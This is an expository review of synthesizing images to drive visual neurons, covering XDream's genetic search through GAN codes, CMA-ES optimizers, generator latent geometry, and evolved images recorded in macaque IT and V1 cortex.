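# Synthesizing images to drive biological visual neurons: evolved GAN codes, inception loops and brain-guided diffusion

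## Background: synthesizing an image to excite a neuron

Activation maximization is the search for the image that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. The unit can be an element of an artificial neural network, a neuron in an animal's visual cortex, or a region of the human brain. Machine-learning researchers developed the technique to find out what the elements of image-recognition networks detect, and neuroscientists later applied it to brains. In their experiments, an algorithm generates images, and a recording device measures the response to each one or a fitted model predicts it. The researchers use these responses to guide the next images or to test the previous ones.

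Three lines of research use this idea. In macaques, researchers use the firing of neurons to guide an evolutionary search through the images that a neural network can generate. In mice, they fit a computer model to the responses of visual cortex, search for the image with the highest predicted response, and show that image to the animal. In humans, they guide diffusion models, a common type of image generator, toward images that should excite a particular region of the brain, as measured by a scan.

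In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly to a bar of light at certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) takes that experiment as the model for synthesizing images to excite a neuron. Neuroscientists call an image that strongly excites a cell its preferred stimulus. According to *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), they found such images through intuition, earlier studies and luck.

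### Visual areas and what researchers record from them

A visual neuron responds to light in only one part of the visual field, its receptive field. In primates, the signals used to recognize objects pass along the ventral stream, a chain of areas that starts at the primary visual cortex (V1) and runs through V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Receptive fields grow along this path, while responses become more complex and less sensitive to low-level changes in the image (Celeghin, Borriero and colleagues, 2023, *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*). V1 cells respond to edges of a particular orientation, and many V4 cells respond to the curvature of part of an object's boundary, as *Joint coding of shape and blur in area V4* summarizes. IT cells have receptive fields that cover much of the visual field and often cross its midline. According to *Cortical mechanisms of sensory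 learning and object recognition*, the stimuli that reliably drive primary areas are far less effective in IT, where faces and objects work better. An experimenter can describe a V1 cell fairly well using striped gratings that vary in orientation and spacing, but nobody has an equivalent list of features to vary for an IT cell.

What counts as a "response" depends on the recording method. An electrode picks up spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal, from one neuron or a few neighbours. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, for example, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) counted the spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after an image appeared and subtracted the background rate. Two-photon calcium imaging uses a microscope to detect a fluorescent indicator that brightens as calcium enters an active cell. The signal is slower than the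 spikes and only indirectly related to them, but it can be recorded from many cells at once and still distinguishes between them, as *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* demonstrated in awake macaques. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, so the human work relies on it. It tracks changes in blood oxygenation over seconds in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each hold tens of thousands of neurons or more. An image that maximizes a region's fMRI signal does not necessarily maximize the firing of any single neuron in it.

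### Too many images to test

According to Ponce and colleagues, a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can take 2^10,000 forms (about 10^3,010), a grayscale patch roughly 10^24,082, and a colour patch roughly 10^72,247. By contrast, Xiao and Kreiman consider 10,000 presentations feasible in a typical experiment.

Even when the test is restricted to photographs, a random sample can fall well short of the best one. Xiao and Kreiman measured this in artificial units from CaffeNet, a variant of the image classifier AlexNet, where they could compute each unit's response to all 1.4 million photographs in the ImageNet collection. The highest response in a random sample grew roughly with the logarithm of the sample size. For an output unit that detects goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs scored 30.67, while the best in the whole collection scored 40.55. In the late layers of the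 network, samples from only ten categories did worse than samples from the whole collection. This may be a problem for neuroscience, since many experiments use a handful of categories. Xiao and Kreiman grant that experimenters do not pick their categories at random, and that a good guess shortens the search.

Experimenters have learned a lot by guessing which feature an area encodes, building stimuli that vary in it, and recording how the cells respond. This is how they found neurons tuned to direction of motion, colour, curvature, hands and faces. Some stimulus sets are quite systematic. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), for example, combined convex and concave boundary pieces into 366 closed shapes and tested 109 V4 cells with them. But these experiments cannot find a feature that nobody put into the set. They may also miss the images that excite a neuron most. Ponce and colleagues cite earlier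 studies in which researchers deformed a stimulus that already worked, and the neurons often fired more to the distorted version. Experimenters can also show random noise and average the frames that precede spikes, but this has revealed little in higher areas because an average cannot capture a non-linear response.

Charles Connor's group at Johns Hopkins University made the search adaptive, so that a neuron's responses to one batch of stimuli determined the next batch. Yamane, Carlson and colleagues (2008), in *A neural code for three-dimensional object shape in macaque inferotemporal cortex*, did this with solid shapes. Each run began with 50 random shapes, which the program made by deforming a closed ellipsoid, and the monkey saw each for 750 milliseconds. Shapes that evoked more spikes were more likely to be morphed into new shapes for the next generation, and the search typically ran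 for eight to ten generations per neuron. Carlson, Rasquinha and colleagues (2011), in *A sparse object coding scheme in area V4*, applied the approach to 165 V4 neurons, using random contours built from Bezier splines, and found a bias toward sharp curvature. Both searches were parametric, and moving the control points of a surface or a curve could never produce an image of fur or a landscape.

Yamane and colleagues argue that a maximum-response stimulus cannot by itself reveal which shape information a neuron encodes, since any part of the stimulus might be responsible for the response. Their algorithm therefore kept drawing ancestors from the whole range of responses, and used weak descendants of strong shapes as data on where a neuron's tuning ends. They then fitted explicit tuning models to these data. Of 250 neurons, 95 gave models that passed their statistical tests. Those models accounted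 for only 32% of the explainable variance on average, but they showed which pieces of surface mattered. The argument against relying on a single maximum also applies to every later method that ends in one image.

### Activation maximization in artificial networks

With an artificial network the experimenter knows every connection weight, and can compute how a unit's response would change with each pixel. Write f(x) for the response of the unit to an image x. Activation maximization then looks for

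x* = argmax f(x),

the image at which f is largest. Nguyen and colleagues credit Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the problem in this form. The standard procedure is gradient ascent. It starts from a random image, computes the derivative of f with respect to every pixel, and takes a small step of size ε uphill:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂f/∂x(t).

The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The procedure climbs one of f's many local peaks, which may not be the highest.

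The resulting image usually looks like noise. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image that strongly excites CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit and that the network classifies as a bell pepper, though a person sees no vegetable in it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the problem to the gradient, which often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning fine variation from one pixel to the next. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, but networks are sensitive to small high-frequency changes. The same weakness produces adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a school bus altered slightly so that a network labels it an ostrich. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same connection. The problem persists in newer networks. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), on visualizing features inside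 diffusion models, uses four techniques to suppress high-frequency noise.

The search has technically succeeded in such a case, because the noise does make f large, but the result reveals very little about how the unit responds to the images a network normally receives. The early remedy was to subtract a penalty R(x) and maximize f(x) − R(x) instead. R might measure total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels. Other versions blur the image at each step, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only robust patterns survive. Nguyen and colleagues judge that these methods match only the local statistics of photographs. The bell pepper image, for example, now has shiny green skin, but in several fragments scattered over the frame. *Sparks of Explainability* objects that smoothing also removes real high-frequency features such as edges, and favours damping the high frequencies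 in the gradient instead, so that a detail can still build up if successive gradients keep reinforcing it.

### Searching through a generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced the hand-written penalty with a trained network. A generator G turns a vector of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The search now runs over codes:

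z* = argmax f(G(z)),

and the finished picture is G(z*). The gradient passes from the unit back through the image and into the code, so that one small step changes many pixels together. The search space also shrinks. The generator that Ponce's group later used in monkeys takes 4,096 numbers and returns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 values. The price is that the search can reach only images that G can draw, and reaches some of those more easily than others. This restriction or bias is the generator prior.

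Many image generators come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other: the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training set rather than the generator, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misjudges. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox used this adversarial training as one of three objectives for a family of generators now known as DeePSim (or DeePSiM). The version relevant here reconstructs a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in fc6, a late layer of AlexNet. It is trained to produce an image that matches the original's pixels, evokes similar features when fed back into the network, and is judged real by the discriminator. Nguyen and colleagues note that it is not quite a generative model, because its training imposes no distribution on the input codes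 and so provides no natural way to sample a random image.

It is unclear how much of the resulting picture comes from the unit and how much from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues took the whole, coherent objects in their 2016 images as evidence that the classifier had learned global structure, and argued that this structure did not come from the prior. But the images got worse as the target network's architecture moved away from that of the network the generator inverts. The generator also produced poor images of human and animal faces, which is a problem for using it on face-selective neurons. They chose their optimization settings for image quality and found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its image was, so a recognizable picture is weak evidence that the search has found what the unit responds to most.

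A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise that has been added to photographs in graded amounts. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and denoises it over many steps. Guidance steers the image by adding the gradient of a predicted response to each denoising step. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related scheme that treats activation maximization as sampling. Each update moves the image toward ones that excite the unit and ones that are probable under the image prior, and adds some random noise.

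### Encoding models

No such gradient is available for a neuron in a brain, because nobody knows the weights between the retina and the cell. The substitute is an encoding model, a function fitted to recorded data that predicts the neuron's response to any image. A common way to build one is to pass the images the animal saw through a network already trained to classify photographs, then fit a regression from the network's activations to the recorded responses. Celeghin and colleagues report that early layers predict V1 well, intermediate layers V4, and the top hidden layers IT, and that similar networks also predict fMRI signals from the human ventral stream.

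Since the fitted model has a gradient, a computer can run the whole search on it with no animal present. But the model is imperfect, so the image that maximizes its response may not maximize the neuron's. Celeghin and colleagues report that convolutional networks, the usual basis for these models, rely more on texture than human vision does, are more impaired by pixel noise and occlusion, and generalize less well. A search that follows the model's gradient can exploit these differences, much as a pixel search exploits a classifier's sensitivity to noise. Detecting this requires a new recording from the neuron.

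### Three lines of work and three meanings of "closed loop"

| Line of work | What the search varies | Source of the gradient | Signal recorded | Timing of brain measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator codes, macaque | Latent codes of a generator | None; firing rates rank the codes | Spikes from one neuron or a few neighbours | During the search, for every batch of images |
| Optimization through a fitted model, mouse | Pixels, under limits such as contrast | Encoding model of the neuron | Calcium signals from individual neurons | Before the search, to fit the model; on a later day, to test the images |
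| Guided diffusion, human | The image as it forms over the denoising steps | Encoding model of fMRI voxels | fMRI signal across a region | Before the search, to fit the model; afterwards only in some studies |

The phrase "closed loop" appears in all three lines of work with different meanings. In the macaque experiments, the loop runs online. The monkey sees a batch of images, the algorithm uses the spike counts to build the next batch, and this cycle repeats until the session ends. This direct loop needs no theory of the neuron. Its scores are real neural responses, so they are subject to variability and adaptation, and the session's length limits how many can be collected.

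In the mouse experiments, researchers close the loop once. They record responses, fit an encoding model, compute each neuron's most exciting input (the image with the highest predicted response), and return to the same neurons on a later day to see whether the prediction holds. In this model-guided loop, the computer can evaluate any number of images, but no new neural responses correct the search while it runs. The later recording is a proper test because the search had no access to those responses.

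In other studies the loop runs only in silico, with a computer model supplying every score. Xiao and Kreiman use "closed loop" for the circuit of generator, neuron and gradient-free optimizer that had already run in monkeys, but they evaluate it entirely on units of artificial networks. This suited their purpose because it let them compare the synthetic images with more than a million photographs, far more than they could show a monkey. But a high score in such a loop measures only the model's response, and whether a brain would respond the same way remains a prediction.

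## Searching a generator's latent space using only firing rates

Ponce and colleagues ran their direct loop in macaques with XDream, a method that needs only a spike count for each image. XDream pairs the DeePSim generator with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps the best candidates and makes new ones by mixing and randomly altering old ones. The name refers to DeepDream, a 2015 Google program that altered pictures by gradient ascent.

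### One generation of XDream

A run starts with 40 codes of 4,096 numbers each. Ponce and colleagues made them by taking 40 random grey textures and using gradient descent on the generator to find a code that approximately reproduced each one. The images came out blurred, but the search only needed varied, fairly neutral starting points.

The generator turns the 40 codes into 40 images. The monkey holds its gaze on a small spot while each image appears over the neuron's receptive field for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 100 to 200 milliseconds. The spike count for each image, less the background rate, is the score of its code. The algorithm converts each score into a z-score z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average of its generation, and then into a probability of becoming a parent:

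pᵢ = exp(0.5 zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.5 zⱼ).

This selection is mild. A code one standard deviation above average is about 1.65 times as likely to be picked as an average one, and a code two standard deviations above is 2.7 times as likely.

The ten best codes pass to the next generation unchanged. The algorithm makes the other 30 by recombination and mutation. For each child, it draws two parents and takes three quarters of the numbers from one and a quarter from the other. Each of the child's 4,096 numbers then has a one-in-four chance of mutation, which adds a random value from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.75. The monkey then sees the images from all 40 codes, including the ten survivors, which get new scores. Ponce and colleagues repeated the cycle for up to 250 generations, and the resulting images excited many of the neurons more than photographs did.

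Because the algorithm compares scores only within a generation, slow changes in the neuron's responsiveness have little effect on the search. If adaptation lowers the response to all 40 images by a similar amount, their ranking stays the same.

A full run of 250 generations tests only about 7,500 different codes, because ten of the 40 codes in each generation carry over to the next. The run takes 10,000 presentations, which last 33 to 50 minutes at 200 to 300 milliseconds each. Ponce and colleagues also showed 40 reference images in every generation to track adaptation, which doubles the display time. With breaks in the monkey's fixation, sessions lasted one to three hours.

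Later experiments used even fewer presentations. *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) gives a typical figure of 1,000 to 3,000 images over 20 to 40 minutes. That is fewer than the 4,096 numbers in a single code, so an experimenter who estimated the gradient by changing one number at a time would run out of time before taking the first step.

### Noise in the spike counts

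The number of spikes an image evokes varies each time the monkey sees it. A common model treats the count as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. Suppose one image evokes 20 spikes on average and another evokes 22. If each appears once, the difference between the two counts has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √42, or about 6.5. The second image evokes more spikes than the first only about 59% of the time, the same number 6% of the time and fewer 35% of the time.

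The experimenter could repeat the images, but would have to show each one about 29 times to rank this pair correctly 95% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 presentations would cover only about 345 different images, or fewer than nine generations.

XDream shows each image once per generation and relies on averaging across the population to reduce the noise. Suppose that 20 of the 40 images share a feature that raises the mean count from 20 to 22. The difference between the two groups' average counts then has a standard deviation of only √(42/20), or 1.45. The group with the feature scores higher about 92% of the time, whereas a single image with the feature outscores a single image without it only 62% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because the images also differ in other ways that add to the variance. Still, images with a useful feature become parents slightly more often, so the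 feature spreads over many generations.

The top-scoring single image is less trustworthy. If all 40 images in a generation had a true mean of 20 spikes, the highest of the 40 counts would still average about 30, and the highest across 10,000 presentations would average about 39. The top-scoring image would still evoke 20 spikes on average if the monkey saw it again. In a real evolution the images do differ, so the top scorer is probably better than average, but its score tends to overstate its true mean because it was selected partly by chance.

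The average response of a whole generation does not have this bias, because the algorithm chose those codes before it had their new scores. Rescoring the ten survivors also limits how long an image can survive because of a lucky score. To estimate the response to one final image reliably, the experimenter has to show it again after the search.

### Tests on artificial units

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on artificial units, treating each as a black box that returned one number per image. The units came from seven image classifiers: CaffeNet, two versions of ResNet, three of Inception, and PlacesCNN, which has CaffeNet's architecture but was trained on photographs of scenes. All seven are convolutional networks designed in 2017 or earlier, so the results do not cover newer architectures such as vision transformers.

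The tests covered 100 units from each of four layers per network and allowed each search 10,000 image presentations, in 500 generations of 20. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the final evolved image scored 72.42, compared with 40.55 for the best ImageNet photograph. Evolved images beat the best ImageNet photograph in nearly all the layers tested. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where XDream did not clearly outperform even 10,000 random photographs.

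The generator's training set made little difference. A generator trained on objects produced effective images for the scene-trained network, and one trained on scenes worked about equally well for both CaffeNet and PlacesCNN. An earlier version of the work, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), also compared generators that inverted different layers of the classifier, along with a search over raw pixels. The pixel search worked as well as the generators for units in conv2, an early layer, but poorly for most deeper units. Generators built on layers from conv4 up performed similarly, except for a weaker one built on the output layer.

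This breadth is encouraging for work on the brain, but the generator and all the targets are convolutional networks. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that DeePSim may suit this kind of search because such networks have similar internal representations, so a unit's response varies in a simple way across the generator's codes. They also cite evidence that convolutional networks resemble the ventral stream, so the advantage might carry over to neurons, but testing more of these networks cannot show whether it does.

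The starting point mattered little as long as it was random. Across ten random starts, the final activation varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation), though the final images differed in their pixels. When Xiao and Kreiman blended the codes of two such images, the resulting image still activated the unit more than most photographs did. But in the late layers fc6 and fc8, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original. These units seem to have several separate activation peaks, or a curved ridge, so activation drops along a straight line between two codes.

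Starting from the 20 best ImageNet photographs for a unit improved the result in deeper layers, most of all in the output layer. So 10,000 presentations were probably not enough for the random starts to reach the maximum activation there. An experimenter recording from a real neuron would rarely know such good images in advance, and starting from mediocre photographs worked no better than starting from random codes.

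Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with two others that estimate a gradient from samples. Finite-difference gradient descent compares the responses to the current code plus and minus a small random vector, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the direction of the next step. Natural evolution strategies also sample around a current code, but they optimize the average response over the whole distribution of samples and adjust the distribution's width during the search. Without noise, both methods beat the genetic algorithm in CaffeNet's late layers and in the output layer of Inception-ResNet-v2, but did worse than it in conv2 and conv4.

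Poisson noise changed the ranking of the three methods. When a good image evoked about 20 spikes, the genetic algorithm matched or beat the other two in all five layers tested. Finite differences did worst and often failed to find a good image. This may be because two codes a small step apart evoke nearly the same true response, as in the earlier example of 20 against 22 spikes, while the noise in each count does not shrink with the step. Averaging three presentations of each image helped finite differences but not the other two methods.

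The genetic algorithm also performed worse. In CaffeNet's output layer, its images were no longer clearly better than the best of 10,000 random photographs. In the other layers tested, its images still beat every ImageNet photograph for around half the units, even when a good image evoked only five spikes.

### CMA-ES

Covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, replaces the population of parents with a cloud of codes around a moving centre. Three quantities describe the cloud: its mean m, a step size σ that sets its overall width, and a covariance matrix C that sets its shape. In each generation the algorithm samples codes from a Gaussian distribution:

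zᵢ = m + σyᵢ, with yᵢ drawn from N(0, C).

The monkey sees the corresponding images, and the algorithm sorts the codes by response, so that z₁ is now the best. The new mean is a weighted average of the top k:

m′ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ.

The weights add up to one, and better codes get larger weights. The weights depend only on the order of the responses, so one unusually high spike count cannot move the mean far. Averaging also cancels part of the noise. If the top 20 codes have equal weights, the random part of the step in each dimension shrinks by a factor of √20, while a feature that the best codes share remains.

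To set the step size, CMA-ES keeps a running record of how the mean has moved, called an evolution path. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) likens it to momentum in gradient descent. In the standard version of the algorithm, the path p and the step size change as follows:

p′ = (1 − c)p + √(c(2 − c)K) · C^(−1/2)(m′ − m)/σ

σ′ = σ · exp[(c/d)(‖p′‖/E − 1)].

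Here c sets how quickly old steps fade from the record, d damps changes in the step size, and K = 1/(w₁² + … + wₖ²) is the effective number of codes in the average. E is the path's average length under random selection. The step size increases when successive steps point in similar directions, making the path longer than E, and decreases when they cancel, making it shorter than E.

The last update changes the shape of the cloud:

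C′ = (1 − a − b)C + a·qqᵀ + b(w₁y₁y₁ᵀ + … + wₖyₖyₖᵀ).

The vector q is a second record of the mean's recent steps, and a and b are learning rates. The two added terms stretch the cloud along directions that have recently produced good codes, so the next generation spreads more widely along them. For DeePSim, C has 4,096 by 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million.

### Comparing optimizers in silico and in monkeys

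Wang and Ponce first tested 12 gradient-free optimizers at their default settings on units from AlexNet and from a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Each search used 3,000 images, and they tested three levels of noise. They divided each result by the highest activation that any method found for that unit. CMA-ES had the highest average score, 0.70, and random search scored 0.14.

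A second round on 70 AlexNet units compared versions of CMA-ES with the 2019 genetic algorithm. The table gives the results averaged over layers and noise levels. A score of 1 would mean the method always matched the highest noise-free activation found for the unit. Wang and Ponce designed SphereCMA after analysing the other algorithms.

| Optimizer | How it makes new codes | Mean score | Seconds for 3,000 images |
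|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Recombination and mutation | 0.333 | 16.6 |
| CMA-ES | Gaussian cloud, full covariance matrix | 0.547 | 97.0 |
| Cholesky CMA-ES | Same, with the matrix stored in a form that is cheaper to update | 0.556 | 42.4 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | Gaussian cloud, one variance per number in the code | 0.563 | 6.6 |
| SphereCMA | Cloud of fixed shape on the surface of a sphere | 0.596 | 25.4 |

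The first three CMA variants in the table did not differ significantly, and together they outperformed the genetic algorithm by about two thirds. Their advantage fell from 96% with noise-free units to 46% at the highest noise level.

Wang and Ponce then tested Cholesky CMA-ES against the genetic algorithm in 14 paired experiments on two monkeys with electrode arrays in V1, V4 and IT. They excluded two experiments in which neither method raised the firing rate significantly. In the other 12, the final generation's firing rate was on average 44% higher with CMA-ES than with the genetic algorithm, close to the 46% difference in the noisiest simulations.

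CMA-ES is probably the better choice for a short session, but how much better is less certain. The genetic algorithm ran with the 2019 settings, which Ponce and colleagues had not extensively optimized, whereas Wang and Ponce tuned the starting step size of Cholesky CMA-ES. A budget of 3,000 images may also have been too small for the genetic algorithm, since Xiao and Kreiman's goldfish run kept improving until about 6,000. In the monkeys, the comparison used the average response to each generation, and an algorithm that keeps producing heavily mutated children will have a low average relative to the response to its best image.

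Xiao and Kreiman's results also suggest that an optimizer's settings affect how well it performs. Their version of natural evolution strategies sampled from an isotropic Gaussian, much as CMA-ES does here in practice, but with noisy units it never clearly beat a genetic algorithm they had tuned for noise.

Covariance adaptation, which gives CMA-ES its name, contributed almost nothing. By default, the learning rates for the covariance matrix C shrink with the square of the number of dimensions, and 1/4,096² is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. After 75 generations of Cholesky CMA-ES, the cloud was still effectively round, with less than 0.02% more variance along its widest direction than along its narrowest.

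Wang and Ponce attribute the success of CMA-ES partly to the geometry of DeePSim's codes. Multiplying a code by a constant mainly changes the image's contrast, so the pattern depends on the code's direction rather than its length. As the mean moves away from the origin, the codes get longer, and a step of the same size turns them through a smaller angle. In the simulations, the spread of codes within a generation fell only from 3.0 to about 2.3, but the average angle between them fell from 90 degrees to about 29. The search therefore began with very different images and ended with small variations on a single image.

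SphereCMA keeps all codes at one length, drops the covariance update, and shrinks the angle between codes on a fixed schedule. It performed clearly better on noise-free units. With noise it had no significant advantage, and at the highest noise level it did worse than diagonal CMA-ES. Wang and Ponce did not report testing it in monkeys.

As codes grow longer during an evolution, their images gain contrast, which usually excites visual neurons more. Some of the rise in firing rate may therefore come from contrast rather than from a better pattern. A random walk also lengthens the codes, so contrast can increase even if selection has no effect.

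The path of the search can be similarly misleading. Wang and Ponce projected the mean code of each generation onto the directions in which it had moved most, and found smooth cosine curves in simulations and in 264 evolutions from monkeys. Searches driven by pure noise also produced these curves, which are typical of random walks in high-dimensional spaces, so the curves alone don't show steady progress toward a goal.

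### Why about 500 dimensions are enough

The search can succeed within 3,000 images, even though it is close to a random walk through 4,096 dimensions, because most of those dimensions barely affect the picture. Wang and Ponce found this in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, published in 2021, a year before the optimizer study.

They measured the difference between two images with LPIPS, a distance computed from the features of a trained convolutional network that approximates human judgments of similarity. Write d(z₀, z) for the distance between the images that the codes z₀ and z produce. For a small step δ away from z₀, the squared distance is approximately

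d²(z₀, z₀ + δ) ≈ δᵀHδ, where H = ½ ∂²d²/∂z², evaluated at z = z₀.

H is half the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the squared image distance, and it describes how small steps in the code change the image. Its eigenvectors are directions in code space. A small step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the squared image distance by about λs². If one direction has an eigenvalue a million times larger than another, the search has to go a thousand times as far along the second to change the image equally.

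Across the generators that Wang and Ponce examined, including DeePSim and BigGAN, the eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a small fraction of the directions accounted for most of the change in the image. A random step does not reveal these differences, because its effect is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. In a space of n dimensions, the variance of this average across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance of the eigenvalues. For DeePSim that is about one part in two thousand, so nearly every random step changes the image at a similar rate.

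The important directions are also much the same everywhere in the space. In generators with DeePSim's type of architecture, the log rates of change along a given set of directions correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 between different codes, so one average Hessian works for the whole space. Wang and Ponce computed it in advance and gave it to CMA-ES, which no longer had to learn a covariance matrix during the search. The modified algorithm took smaller steps along directions where the image changes quickly and could ignore those where it hardly changes. For units in AlexNet, they cut the search from 4,096 dimensions to 500 without lowering the highest activation reached. In BigGAN, the same method reached higher activations than ordinary CMA-ES.

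Human observers confirmed that some directions have little visible effect. Wang and Ponce showed 185 online participants images altered along different eigenvectors, using BigGAN and three other generators but not DeePSim. For the directions with the largest eigenvalues, 93.5% reported a change, compared with 48.5% for those with the smallest, even though the steps along the latter were five to ten times longer.

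This explains how a noisy search can drift with little effect on the neuron's response. Most of the random movement in the mean code is in directions that barely change the image. Differences in firing can guide the search only in the other directions.

But the figure of 500 comes from AlexNet units, and LPIPS is also built on a convolutional network. A neuron might respond strongly to a change that scores low on LPIPS. In their later study, Wang and Ponce used the 264 monkey runs to check whether evolutions favoured directions with large eigenvalues. Within the top 800 directions, the correlation between eigenvalue and distance travelled was 0.32, compared with about 0.2 for noise-driven searches from the same starting codes and 0.74 for the artificial units. The monkeys' neurons steered the search toward directions that change the image more, but much less consistently than the artificial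 units did.

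## Images evolved by macaque inferotemporal neurons

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 XDream evolutions in IT in six macaques. The driver unit was either a single neuron or a few neighbouring cells. To measure how much the response changed during a run, they fitted a levelling-off curve to the mean firing rate r in each generation g:

r(g) = c + a(1 − e^(−g/τ)).

Here c is the starting rate, a is the total change, and τ sets how slowly the curve flattens. The change was significant in 45 of the 46 runs, and the average change per monkey ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second.

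As a control, each generation included 40 fixed reference images, including faces, body parts, places and line drawings. If a neuron had become more excitable during the session, its response to these images would have risen too. But the average change in this response ranged from −11 to 9 spikes per second across the monkeys, and it was significant in only 15 runs. The reference images cannot rule out an effect of contrast, though, because their contrast stays fixed while the contrast of the evolving images tends to rise.

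Ponce and colleagues describe neuron Ri-10 in most detail. It was in the posterior part of IT (the end nearest V4) of a monkey called Ri. At first it responded more to the reference images than to the synthetic ones. Over the run, its fitted response to the synthetic images rose by 51.5 spikes per second, while its response to the references fell by 15.5. Two more evolutions on other days produced similar pictures of a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounder region with several dark spots. When the monkey later saw 2,550 natural images, five of the ten that drove the neuron most strongly showed the head and torso of a monkey.

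Other sites also produced recurring features. One repeatedly evolved a black dot on a tan background, and another, which responded best to photographs of places, evolved shapes with straight edges. Ponce and colleagues checked whether images from the same site were alike by comparing 19 pairs from repeat runs at one site with 618 pairs from different monkeys. They tried 20 similarity measures, and with the best one, a simple threshold separated the two groups about as accurately as it did for units in CaffeNet.

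### What "better than natural" means

Ponce and colleagues also compared the highest response to any evolved image with the highest response to any reference image in the same run. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and in 24 of those the evolved image evoked the higher response.

For the sites that the paper illustrates, the "natural" reference images came from a set of 108 pictures or a larger set of 2,550. Even a much larger sample can miss the best photographs, as happened with CaffeNet's goldfish unit, so a photograph that excites an IT neuron more than any in these sets could easily exist.

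The comparison also favours the evolved images because each maximum is the highest response to a single presentation, and late evolved images are presented many more times in total than the best photograph. Suppose all these images evoke 20 spikes on average, with Poisson noise. In a run of 200 generations, the monkey might see 4,000 late evolved images, and the highest count would average about 38. The best photograph in a set of 108 would appear about 74 times, and its highest count would average about 31. Other photographs that are nearly as good would narrow this gap. The significance test would not correct for it, because it tests whether the two collections of responses are interchangeable, and they are not if one contains many more good images.

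The later test of Ri-10 is more convincing. Two days after the evolution, the monkey saw the 2,550 natural images again alongside the top evolved image from each of 210 generations. Each image was shown 10 to 12 times, so the averages were less affected by chance, and the natural images had more chances to produce the highest response because there were more of them. The strongest responses were still to late evolved images. Site Ge-7 was an exception, responding slightly more, by four spikes per second, to photographs of a familiar animal-care worker in a mask and gown than to its evolved images.

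Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used a harder comparison, testing evolved images against reference images chosen because they already excited the site. They ran more than 250 evolutions in two monkeys with CMA-ES and the same generator. Near the border of V1 and V2, the evolved images evoked a higher mean response than the references in 97% of experiments in one monkey and 89% in the other. In IT, the figures were 61% and 55%. The method therefore beats well-chosen photographs in IT only somewhat more often than not, at least within the length of a session.

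### Checks in V1 and across whole arrays

In V1, researchers can compare an evolved image with tuning they already know how to measure. Ponce and colleagues ran six evolutions at four V1 sites in a seventh monkey, interleaving the evolving images with striped gratings at four orientations. Because each receptive field covered about 0.8 degrees of the visual field and the images were 3 degrees wide, they analyzed only the central patch of each evolved image. They used a Fourier transform to find which orientations dominated the patch, then correlated this profile with the site's response to the gratings. The correlation averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 after shuffling, and was significant in five of the six experiments.

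This is good evidence that the search can recover a known preference. But orientation is one simple property, and an IT site may respond to a combination of features that no independent test can confirm.

Images can also be evolved to drive a whole patch of cortex. In three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues scored each image by the average response across an array of up to 32 electrodes spaced 0.4 millimetres apart. The average rose in all three, but the share of individual sites whose firing increased was 61% in monkey Ri, 93% in another and 99.5% in the third. An image can therefore raise a region's average without increasing the response at many of its sites. In Ri, where nearby sites responded to similar photographs, the evolved images resembled those from single sites. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the approach could work with coarser signals, including fMRI.

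### Predicting responses to new photographs

An evolved image is more informative if it predicts how the neuron will respond to other images. Ponce and colleagues tested whether it does using fc6, the AlexNet layer that DeePSim was trained to invert. They passed the final evolved image and a library of 60,000 or 100,300 photographs through AlexNet, and correlated the evolved image's 4,096 fc6 activations with those of each photograph. They showed the monkey the ten most correlated photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least correlated, all in the same session.

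They repeated the test after three or four evolutions of one unit in each of three monkeys. The evolved images evoked the highest responses, followed by the nearest photographs, and the middle and far photographs evoked the lowest. With each step from near to middle to far, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey.

Similarity to the evolved image predicted the neuron's firing. This finding is not circular, even though both the generator and the distance measure depend on fc6, because the neuron's responses to the photographs were new recordings that could have turned out to be unrelated to the AlexNet ranking.

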